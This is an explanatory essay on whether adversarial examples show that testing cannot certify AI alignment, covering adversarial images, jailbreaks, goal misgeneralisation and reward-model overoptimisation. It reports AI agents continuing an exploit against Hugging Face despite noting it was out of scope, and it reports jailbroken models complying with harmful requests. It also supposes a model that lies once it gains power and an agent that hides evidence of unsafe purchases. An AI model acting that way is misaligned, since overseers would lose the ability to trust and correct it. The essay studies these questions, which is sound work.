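# How strongly adversarial examples support the claim that alignment cannot be certified by testing

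## What adversarial examples are and what certifying alignment by testing would mean

An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though a person would see nothing in it to justify the error. The best-known ones are photographs whose pixels a program has changed by amounts too small to notice. An image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) that labeled the original photograph correctly mislabels the altered one, often with high confidence. Researchers in computer vision and computer security have studied such inputs intensively since 2013.

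Developers want their AI systems to be aligned, which roughly means that the systems act as people intend, and they test for this before release. Some writers think adversarial examples show that such tests are worth much less than they seem. If a classifier can score almost perfectly and still fail on pictures that look the same to people as ones it got right, then perhaps a powerful AI system could pass every evaluation and still be capable of something catastrophic. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what people expect a passed test to establish.

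### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

The standard evidence that an image classifier works is a low error count on labelled pictures that its developers held back during training. People used to infer from a low count, though few spelled it out, that a network that labels a picture correctly will also correctly label any picture that looks the same.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this inference fails. Training lowers a network's error by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers instead kept the weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network return a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every network they studied and every picture they tried, and the altered picture was hard to tell from the original by eye.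 They altered a variety of pictures that AlexNet, a network for labelling photographs, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Their most telling comparison used a small network for reading handwritten digits, with a test error of 1.64%. Distortions averaging 0.058, found by searching for ones that would fool that network, raised its error rate on its training digits from 0% to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. When they raised the noise to size 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The network therefore tolerated heavy random noise much better than small distortions chosen to fool it.

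Adversarial examples built against one network can also fool networks from other training runs, even ones trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of the digit data and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. When they enlarged the distortions to size 0.1, examples built against the two networks trained on one half caused error rates of 43% and 22% in the network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

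A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that the search could take very little computation. Their method uses one calculation to find, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction in a single step. In their most famous example, the classifier labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. A very simple model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under larger changes that still left the digits readable. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the same method produced error rates of 63–69% over a wide range of strengths on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs.

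Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They described the result as "a Potemkin village" that looks sound only on naturally occurring data. That may be too strong, since a model can have learned a lot about pandas and still fail on some inputs. But the test scores, though accurate as counts of mistakes, did not justify people's inference that the models had learned the concepts.

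Researchers have never settled on one definition of "adversarial example." Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper, prefers a broad definition, under which it is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) stays closer to the original sense, a natural-looking input that differs slightly from a real one. The narrower sense matters for the argument about testing because it requires a person to judge what counts as an error. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a program can find inputs on which the loss is high but cannot determine whether they are adversarial examples. People have to look at the inputs and decide whether the model or the label is wrong.

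### Average-case and worst-case risk

Two different quantities lie behind all this. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad an output is (in the simplest case, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). The average-case risk is the expected loss on inputs drawn at random from a stated source $D$:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,]$$

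The worst-case risk is the largest loss anywhere in a stated set $S$ of permitted inputs:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in S} L(f(x),y)$$

An ordinary test score estimates a model's average-case risk. If a model fails on one input in a billion, that risk is 0.000000001, but its worst-case risk, over any set that includes the bad input, is 1. Reducing the average-case risk therefore does not necessarily reduce the worst-case risk.

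*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example of a classifier that makes no errors on its task but is easy to fool. Some images contain a single vertical line and others a single horizontal line, and the vertical-line images are very slightly brighter overall. A classifier that only adds up the pixel values gets every image right, so its average-case risk is zero. Darkening a vertical-line image very slightly changes the classifier's answer, though anyone can see that the line is still vertical. Within this task, every linear classifier with a perfect score has the same weakness. A more flexible classifier that detects the line's direction also gets a perfect score but is far harder to fool.

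Worst-case risk means little until someone states the set $S$. If it contains every possible arrangement of pixels, most of its members are static with no right answer. Researchers therefore usually start from real pictures and permit a limited set $\Delta$ of changes $\delta$ to each. Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the resulting quantity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

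which takes the worst case around each picture and then averages over pictures. This is a hybrid. A model that does well on it has passed a hard test near the kinds of picture in $D$, and its behaviour on other kinds of picture remains open. The choice of $\Delta$ matters too. Small pixel changes are the usual choice, mostly because everyone agrees that they leave the right label alone, but Mądry's slides also list rotations and shifts, which fool good vision models just as well.

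### Why random tests miss what a search finds

A short calculation shows how a system can be almost unaffected by random changes to its input but easily misled by deliberately chosen ones. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can be represented as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Suppose each number is then changed by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

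If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the little contributions push the score the same way:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. What remains has a typical size (a standard deviation) that grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

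The ratio is about 388, the square root of 150,528. The two changes are equally invisible because each moves every value by the same tiny amount.

Suppose the picture's score stands 0.59 above the point at which the label changes. An aligned change lowers the score by ten times that margin. A random change would have to land about 39 standard deviations from its mean to cover the margin, which has a probability below one in $10^{326}$. A tester who tried random patterns would never see a failure on any feasible budget, and would correctly report that the classifier withstands random noise. Someone who knows the weights can cause a failure deliberately, and getting 55% of the signs right is enough to cover the margin.

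That last figure also helps resolve an apparent conflict between the two early papers. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" scattered among normal inputs, while Goodfellow and colleagues objected that they fill broad, continuous regions. In the linear example, both descriptions are partly right. More than $10^{44{,}000}$ different sign patterns break the classifier, so the failures are not isolated, but they are a negligible fraction of all patterns.

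Real networks are not linear, so the example shows a mechanism but can't be used to predict how far an actual network's output will move. There is reason to think the mechanism partly carries over. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build networks from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train, and the success of their one-step method is evidence that the linear approximation often holds well enough over small distances. Fawzi and colleagues proved the square-root gap for linear classifiers, and Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not bend too sharply.

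Geometry is probably not the whole explanation either. Mądry's slides describe an experiment in which researchers altered pictures of dogs until a classifier took them for cats, then labelled them "cat". They did the reverse with pictures of cats and trained a new model only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new model told dogs from cats correctly in 78% of ordinary photographs, so the invisible patterns evidently carried real information about the categories. If so, training that rewards only accuracy encourages a model to use those patterns, and a test that measures only accuracy will count their use as success.

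### Three meanings of "certify"

Certifying a system, in the sense that matters for deciding whether to release it, means justifying in advance a stated bound on the chance or possibility of catastrophic behaviour. But people use the word in at least three senses, and the claim that testing cannot certify alignment changes greatly depending on which one is meant.

The most demanding is proof, an argument that no input in a stated set leads to a forbidden output. Testing can supply this only by trying every input, and for the small picture above, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish testing, which is running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, from verification, which is producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave across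 a very broad range of conditions. Finding ten failures shows that there are at least ten, but a guarantee against an attacker needs a reason to believe that the number of failures is below some limit. Existing methods of proof for classifiers typically establish that the label stays constant within a small distance of a particular picture, and nobody can list in advance all the pictures that will matter. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, offers a theorem that, in the general case, no procedure can avoid certifying any misaligned system, cover every input and finish in a practical amount of time, though any two of these are possible together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on results of this kind but concedes that they leave room for proofs about restricted systems and narrow properties.

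A weaker goal is a justified bound on the probability of failure, such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than one use in a million ends in serious harm". Testing is the natural way to establish such a bound, and the remark that tests only ever reveal failures needs qualifying here. If testers draw inputs at random from the same source that will supply them in use, a run of passes puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The number of tests that can be run limits how tight this bound can be, and the bound holds only if the source stays the same. A difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift, and an adversary who searches for bad inputs causes an extreme case of it.

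Other evidence only raises confidence. A system that behaves well on a broad range of hard tests deserves more trust than one that has not taken them, even if nobody can quantify the difference. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) writes mostly about what tests cannot do but acknowledges that they detect concrete failures and reduce risk in practice.

If "certify" means prove, the claim that testing cannot certify alignment is true of any system with a vast range of inputs, and adversarial examples weren't needed to show this. The claim is false if "certify" only means raise confidence. The serious disagreement is over how low an upper bound on the probability of failure testing can justify, especially whether that bound can be low enough when a single failure could be a catastrophe.

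### What alignment adds to accuracy

A photograph of a panda used to test an image classifier is already labelled "panda". Such labels let researchers count errors by the million and build adversarial examples automatically, because they assume that a picture very close to a labelled one has the same label. Alignment concerns a system's aims and conduct, and there is no comparable set of correct answers for those.

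The difference between accuracy and alignment is clearest when a system reads its situation correctly but still acts badly. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside its intended scope, then carried on because its peers were doing it. A better classifier of situations would not have helped. Competently pursuing something that a system's developers did not intend is usually called goal misalignment.

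Alignment tests have no answer key, partly because what people intend is hard to pin down. Großmann points out that nobody can observe intentions directly and that people's values conflict and change. Bad outcomes don't settle whether a system is aligned either, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to do none. Santos-Grueiro treats alignment as a latent property that governs behaviour across all possible interactions, while a test records only a finite number of them. Two systems with different aims may behave identically in every recorded interaction and differ elsewhere, in which case nobody can distinguish them from the test results. Image research relies on the shortcut of assuming that whatever lies close to an acceptable case is acceptable too, but a reader commenting under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that this assumption doesn't hold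 here. For example, changing one character in a command to delete a folder may make it delete a different folder.

Großmann does accept that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, and anyone can check conduct against a list. Some of the conduct that worries people most, like breaking into another company's computers, is also easy to recognise once it has happened. But there is no general key that covers conduct nobody thought to list.

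For language models, the closest counterpart of the adversarial image is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Unlike the altered panda, which looks normal to people, a jailbreak may look bizarre or openly malicious. The two are similar mainly in that people find them by searching for failures that ordinary tests missed.

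## The argument that passed tests leave catastrophic failures hidden

Getting from an altered panda to a dangerous AI system takes several steps, and the people who make the argument tend to dwell on one or two of them and take the rest for granted. Set out in full, and as strongly as the evidence allows, it has five premises:

1. Systems with excellent test scores had failures that were easy to find by searching for them.
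2. The cause is general. Training settles a model's behaviour only where the training data pin it down, so conduct and goals are as exposed as perception.
3. In a powerful enough system, some of these failures would be catastrophic.
4. The system will meet the inputs that trigger them, or something will seek those inputs out.
5. No feasible programme of tests finds all the failures first.

The conclusion is that passing tests cannot certify a system's alignment, where certifying means justifying a low upper bound on the chance of catastrophe.

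For image classifiers, the first premise is hard to dispute. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues which shows that the failures a search finds can belong to the same population of inputs that the tests sampled. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors in 10 million samples. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so parts of the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, and some points on the spheres fell on the wrong side.

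### From pictures to conduct

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defences for image classifiers, drew the parallel with alignment in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A language model refuses if someone plainly asks it how to end all humans, but there are a great many ways to reword the question and get an answer. Carlini said such models look aligned on the inputs people would naturally try, but their developers want them to be aligned in the worst case. For images, he gave the example of a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After changes that people can barely see, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. He granted that this mistake threatens nobody, but he was worried by how easily anyone could make a learned system behave arbitrarily badly.

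Carlini mostly reported a resemblance, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more general claim about the cause. In a 2018 comment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes, he predicted that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, would keep producing "weird squiggles" in whatever the network learned. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the network departs from what people meant by their labels. The reasoning is that labelled examples constrain the network only at those examples, and its behaviour elsewhere is whatever the adjustments happened to produce.

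Yudkowsky expected that, by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent would have squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence", and he thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that adversarial training would probably work with enough model capacity and data. Because Yudkowsky specified a powerful intelligence, a developer who searches hard and finds nothing hasn't refuted him, since a cleverer searcher might still succeed. This makes the prediction hard to test, though it does describe the relevant case if the system will one day be more capable than its testers.

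The departures can also be systematic, since the classifier in the experiment with dogs and cats had learned patterns that really did predict the labels. Similarly, an AI system could learn habits that reliably earn approval during training but aren't what the developers wanted.

Jailbreaks are the main evidence that something like this happens. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on an online forum, considers only flagrantly harmful requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. Somebody words the request in a way that the safety training did not cover, and the model complies. The essay argues that the model appears to know the request is harmful even while complying, and that the training signal was correct, since nobody ever rated a nerve agent recipe as a good answer. On this account, the model learned some narrower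 pattern that matched "don't help people do serious harm" on the training prompts but not elsewhere. That would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different aim.

This is much closer to alignment than the cat image misclassified as guacamole, but it depends heavily on the claim that the model can recognize that it should refuse. The claim is most plausible for prompts that only reword a request. If the prompt tells a false story in which helping would be right, the model may have helped because it treated the story as true.

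Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader version of the case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, compares an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both act helpfully in ordinary use, so ordinary use can't distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases, such as jailbreaks. They write that the best jailbreakers often break a new model within hours of its release, and that no amount of training or safety testing by AI companies had prevented it.

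Some of their other examples involve no adversary. ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of vulnerable people over long conversations, even though language models readily describe that behaviour as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without being friendly. They also admit that the model may somehow lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation, in which case the failure would be a lapse of judgement and little evidence about its drives. Because they picked their cases for being worrying, the list shows that such failures occur but not how often.

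Repairs seem to follow the same pattern as the original training. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), a position paper that compares safety training to the arms races of computer security, developers patch the specific attack somebody has found, and many similar attacks may still work. This is what one would expect if training determines behaviour only near its examples. The paper extends the comparison from jailbreaks to loss of control and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by means its developers did not want.

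### How a hidden failure would come to matter

Support for the third premise has to come from what more powerful systems will be able to do, because mislabelling a photograph is not a catastrophe. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, gives control of critical infrastructure as an example in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could contain an irreversible disaster. Navaie cites commercial aviation, which aims to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but only as an analogy, because alignment has no accident record for calculating base rates and no settled list of ways to fail.

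A catastrophic failure does harm only if something triggers it. Carlini proposes using adversaries to estimate the worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. But an adversary's success doesn't show that the failure would happen by chance. The linear classifier in the previous section was practically impossible to fool by chance, even though it was easy to fool on purpose. An argument from adversarial examples to disaster therefore needs a reason to expect the bad inputs to turn up.

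Malicious people may search for inputs that make an AI system fail, and jailbreaking shows that plenty of them will put in the effort. The system may also do the searching itself. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a learned function that rates proposed actions and almost never errs on the kinds of input that arise naturally. Suppose a planner generates billions of plans, scores each with this function and carries out the one with the highest score. If the function wildly overrates one plan in a billion, the planner is likely to come across such a plan and will then choose it over all the sensible ones. This is probably the best link between adversarial examples and alignment, because the system's ordinary operation pushes it toward bad inputs without anyone intending harm.

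Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a change in circumstances. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of their supplement, they divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to and the time after. Developers can test only in the first period but need the results to hold in the second. They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse power over a country. While the townspeople can still beat him up, Bob doesn't face the choice of whether to abuse power that no one can take from him.

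Yudkowsky and Soares argue that faking the opportunity would not solve the problem, because an AI that testers can fool is less capable than one that would recognize a real opportunity, and because being told about a weapon differs noticeably from having built one. They think that examining the AI's internal workings would help only to the extent that the examiners had a correct theory of how its mind will change as it grows more capable. That theory would also be untested in the conditions that matter.

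*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the same point with space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had vacuum chambers on Earth but couldn't reproduce eleven months of zero gravity there. The essay concludes that statistical guarantees fail when the conditions of use differ from those of testing. That is correct about formal guarantees, but it doesn't mean engineers can't get such things right. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers occasionally do so on the first try, when they understand well what they are building.

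*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. If capability grows gradually, developers will see many intermediate systems with intermediate opportunities, and each would be a fairly close test of the next. *Irretrievability* answers this kind of objection by pointing out that the Mars Observer also travelled to Mars continuously. Gradual change helps only if people have time to learn from the early stages and can survive the early mistakes. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the intermediate tests would reveal.

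This part of the argument depends very little on adversarial examples. Testers know they want to see how a model behaves when it has a real chance to seize power, but they have no safe way to create that situation. That problem is very different from an adversarial example, where testers happened to miss a faint pattern of pixels.

### Dijkstra's remark, and what adversarial examples add to it

The fifth premise is much older than the research on image classifiers. In July 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His favourite illustration, from *On the reliability of programs*, was a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, and the machine could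 do $2^{14}$ multiplications a second, so checking them all would take

$$\frac{2^{54}}{2^{14}} = 2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds},$$

or roughly 30,000 years. Testing a random sample would not help much, he argued, because it can miss whole classes of critical cases. There are exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, if a function has few enough possible inputs, somebody can simply try them all.

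Language models have too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all. Arvan calls the number uncountable, which is an exaggeration, since a model with a fixed maximum input length has a finite number of possible prompts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads), there are still $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

Premise 5 was available decades before the altered panda image, so it's fair to ask why the argument needs adversarial examples at all. Dijkstra's remark applies just as well to a pocket calculator, which people trust without hesitation. Dijkstra explained that this trust is justified because engineers can study how the mechanism works and convince themselves that if a few tested cases come out right, all the others must as well.

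Nobody can yet reason that way about a large neural network in full. People relied instead on the resemblance between tested and untested inputs, and adversarial examples showed that this resemblance is not a safe guide, at least for ordinary networks and for similarity as people judge it. Dijkstra's remark is compatible with every untested case being fine, but Szegedy and colleagues found a failure close to every picture they tried. These failures also often carry over from one model to another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that one wouldn't expect different hastily written programs to share a bug, so checking one model's answers against another's may give less protection than the same practice gives in conventional software.

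But adversarial examples are also some evidence in favor of testing, since researchers found them by testing. Carlini was struck by how much easier the search is than in conventional security work. An attacker can run gradient descent on the input to an image classifier, but nobody can run it on a compiled program to list its bugs. Similarly, Goodfellow and Papernot observed in 2017 that models were so easy to break that testing them on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws.

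A search for adversarial examples gives no reason to believe that it has found them all. A model that withstands a quick one-step attack may fall to a slower one, as Goodfellow and Papernot warned. The people running the search also make mistakes, as Carlini showed with a defence that had appeared at a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and when he ran the attack from the original evaluation on a subset of them, accuracy rose to 100%. This was suspicious because an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

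Carlini expected language models to be harder to assess than image classifiers. A wrong label is easy to define, but there is no formula for "the model gave instructions for building a bomb", and an attacker can't adjust text smoothly because it comes in discrete pieces. He allowed that text might prove easier to defend than images, since there are far fewer possible inputs, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He could judge a defence for an image classifier in two days, and he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

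### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People who accept most of these premises still disagree about what follows. Goodfellow and Papernot draw the modest conclusion that tests are insufficient on their own. They think that testing on naturally occurring inputs is sufficient for traditional uses of machine learning, but that a guarantee against an attacker requires verification. Dijkstra wanted programmers to rely mainly on reasoning about a program's structure and to use fewer and fewer tests.

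Navaie goes a little further, arguing that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. But Navaie also compares safety research to clinical trials, which make medical claims more reliable even though they can't cover every patient. Navaie proposes safety claims that outsiders can inspect and contest, without promising certification. Carlini's advice to alignment researchers also fits a modest version of the argument. He urged them to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, which assumes that such problems exist.

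The strong conclusion is that passing tests gives almost no assurance. Arvan states it most bluntly, writing that safety testing can "at best provide an illusion" that developers have solved the problem. He compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. All the evidence before that date fits both functions. The date has passed without such a takeover, which rules out the second function but not the same function with a later date.

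Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position on superintelligence, but they give failures more weight than passes. They regard an AI's insistence that it is friendly as very weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it said so. They do count bad behaviour in unusual conditions as informative, and much of their case depends on it. It is reasonable to discount a pass when a misaligned system would also have passed, but some tests are harder for such a system to pass.

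A more serious problem for Arvan's argument is that two hypotheses can fit the same data without being equally likely. Every inference from past to future has alternatives that fit the past perfectly, so by Arvan's reasoning nobody could learn from experience that a bridge will hold tomorrow. His own remedy, managing AI through policing and social incentives as societies do with people, also depends on learning from agents' past behavior. To reach the strong conclusion, he needs evidence that training tends to produce the bad functions.

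Adversarial examples provide some of that evidence by showing that training routinely produces functions that fit the data but differ from the one people intended. They don't show that training tends to produce functions that behave well until they gain power, and the strong conclusion needs evidence much closer to that.

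## The objection that misreading an input is not having the wrong goal

According to premise 2, conduct and goals are as vulnerable as perception, because training determines all three only where the data constrain them. This is the step most open to objection. An image classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole has misread a picture, and it isn't obvious why that should be evidence of what some other system will try to do.

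Suppose a company asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest machine parts that meet a safety standard. A supplier sends a forged certificate, the agent accepts it as genuine, and the company ends up with a bad batch. The agent had a false belief about one document. If shown a lab report that the parts fail the standard, it cancels the order, and it reads the next supplier's certificate correctly.

Suppose instead that training left the agent pursuing low recorded costs. It reads every certificate correctly, but it buys unsafe parts whenever they are cheaper and nobody is likely to notice, and it has a reason to hide the lab report. Greater skill would make the first agent better at spotting forgeries and this one better at getting unsafe parts past the inspectors.

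False beliefs can do terrible damage if the agent controls something dangerous, and a determined attacker can induce many of them. But they are usually local and erratic, and they don't form a plan. An agent with a wrong goal pursues it in case after case and works around obstacles. One way to distinguish the two is to correct the agent's beliefs and see whether its conduct changes. The agent in the Hugging Face attack had already written that the exploit was out of scope, so it had few false beliefs left to correct.

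So we can't infer the number of bad goals from the number of misread pictures. But Premise 2 requires only some reason to think that the process that produces fragile perception also produces unintended aims. The best evidence for such a common cause comes from why classifiers fail, and from what happens when developers train one model to get high scores from another.

### Predictive patterns that nobody intended

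Mądry and his co-authors published a fuller version of the dogs-and-cats experiment from his slides in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They used the same relabelling method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and on a restricted version of ImageNet. They altered each training picture so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a new target category, and labelled it with that category.

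They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every picture of a dog, for example, might get the target "cat". The fixed rule is harsher because the visible content of the pictures then consistently points to the wrong answer. They then trained new classifiers on each set and tested them on normal pictures.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet pictures |
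|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that a little useful visible information leaks into the random version. This leakage can't easily explain the fixed-rule result, because a classifier that relied on visible content there would do worse on normal pictures. The new classifiers must have learned mostly from changes that people can't see.

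The explanation that Ilyas and colleagues give is simple to state formally. Take a task with two categories, which the labels $y$ mark as +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

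$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using features that meet the first condition, whether or not they meet the second. People care about ears and tails, but for a classifier these are only two of many predictive features. When the researchers used ordinary training on a dataset that kept mainly the features an attack-resistant model relied on, the resulting classifiers were much harder to fool.

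This undermines part of the objection. Many of the classifier's mistakes look erratic to people but come from a rule that it applies consistently and that works very well on ordinary pictures. An adversarial change alters the picture so that the rule no longer gives the correct label. An agent that learned an unintended proxy for its goal would be in a similar position. The buying agent, for example, might have learned to keep recorded costs low because low recorded costs went along with good purchasing throughout its training.

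The resemblance has limits, and researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the theory and describes the fragile features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them respond to small patterns entangled with things people do recognise, while others respond to accidents of the dataset. Only the accidents look much like a proxy unrelated to the intended target. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human perception is less acute. It also reports an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. Some adversarial examples don't fit the theory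 at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some that exploit no useful feature, so a new model can't learn anything general from them.

More importantly for alignment, the classifier used its odd features to do the job it was trained to do. The buying agent might likewise have the right goal, buying safe parts, while recognising them by cues that no engineer understands. Also, someone else has to alter the picture to make a classifier's rule disagree with the label, whereas an agent that pursues low recorded costs makes the records differ from the actual costs through its own work.

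### Training one model to please another

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a different argument. It concedes much of the objection, allowing that an aligned system would not necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could fool it. Its main concern is the other models that developers use to align such a system.

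Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they commonly collect human judgements about pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This pushes the main model toward answers that deserve their high scores, but also toward answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Gradient descent alone may therefore fill the role of the adversary, even if nobody intends any harm.

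The strongest answer to the objection is that one model's misreading can become another model's learned behavior. When a reward model overrates some kind of answer, the main model trained on its scores learns to give that kind of answer regularly and competently, without having to misread anything itself.

How much this matters depends on the training method. FAR.AI's essay includes a table of risk ratings, which it calls subjective. The risk is rated high for training against a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. It is rated only low to medium for imitating human demonstrations, because the main model gets no reward for exploiting a helper. Tools for auditing a finished model get the same rating. A model could in principle fool an audit if it knew about the audit and had long-term aims of its own, but it would know little about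 the tests and could not practise on them. Developers still create some pressure towards models that fool the audit whenever they use it to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured the basic effect a few months earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. At each stage they could compare the smaller reward model's score with the gold score, which was the intended target.

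The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. When the researchers optimised by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gain in the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the formula puts it back at zero, and beyond that the optimised answers are worse than the original ones. The researchers settled on this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then checked it against new runs with values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, where the model's weights change as it earns reward, a slightly different formula fitted better:

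$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

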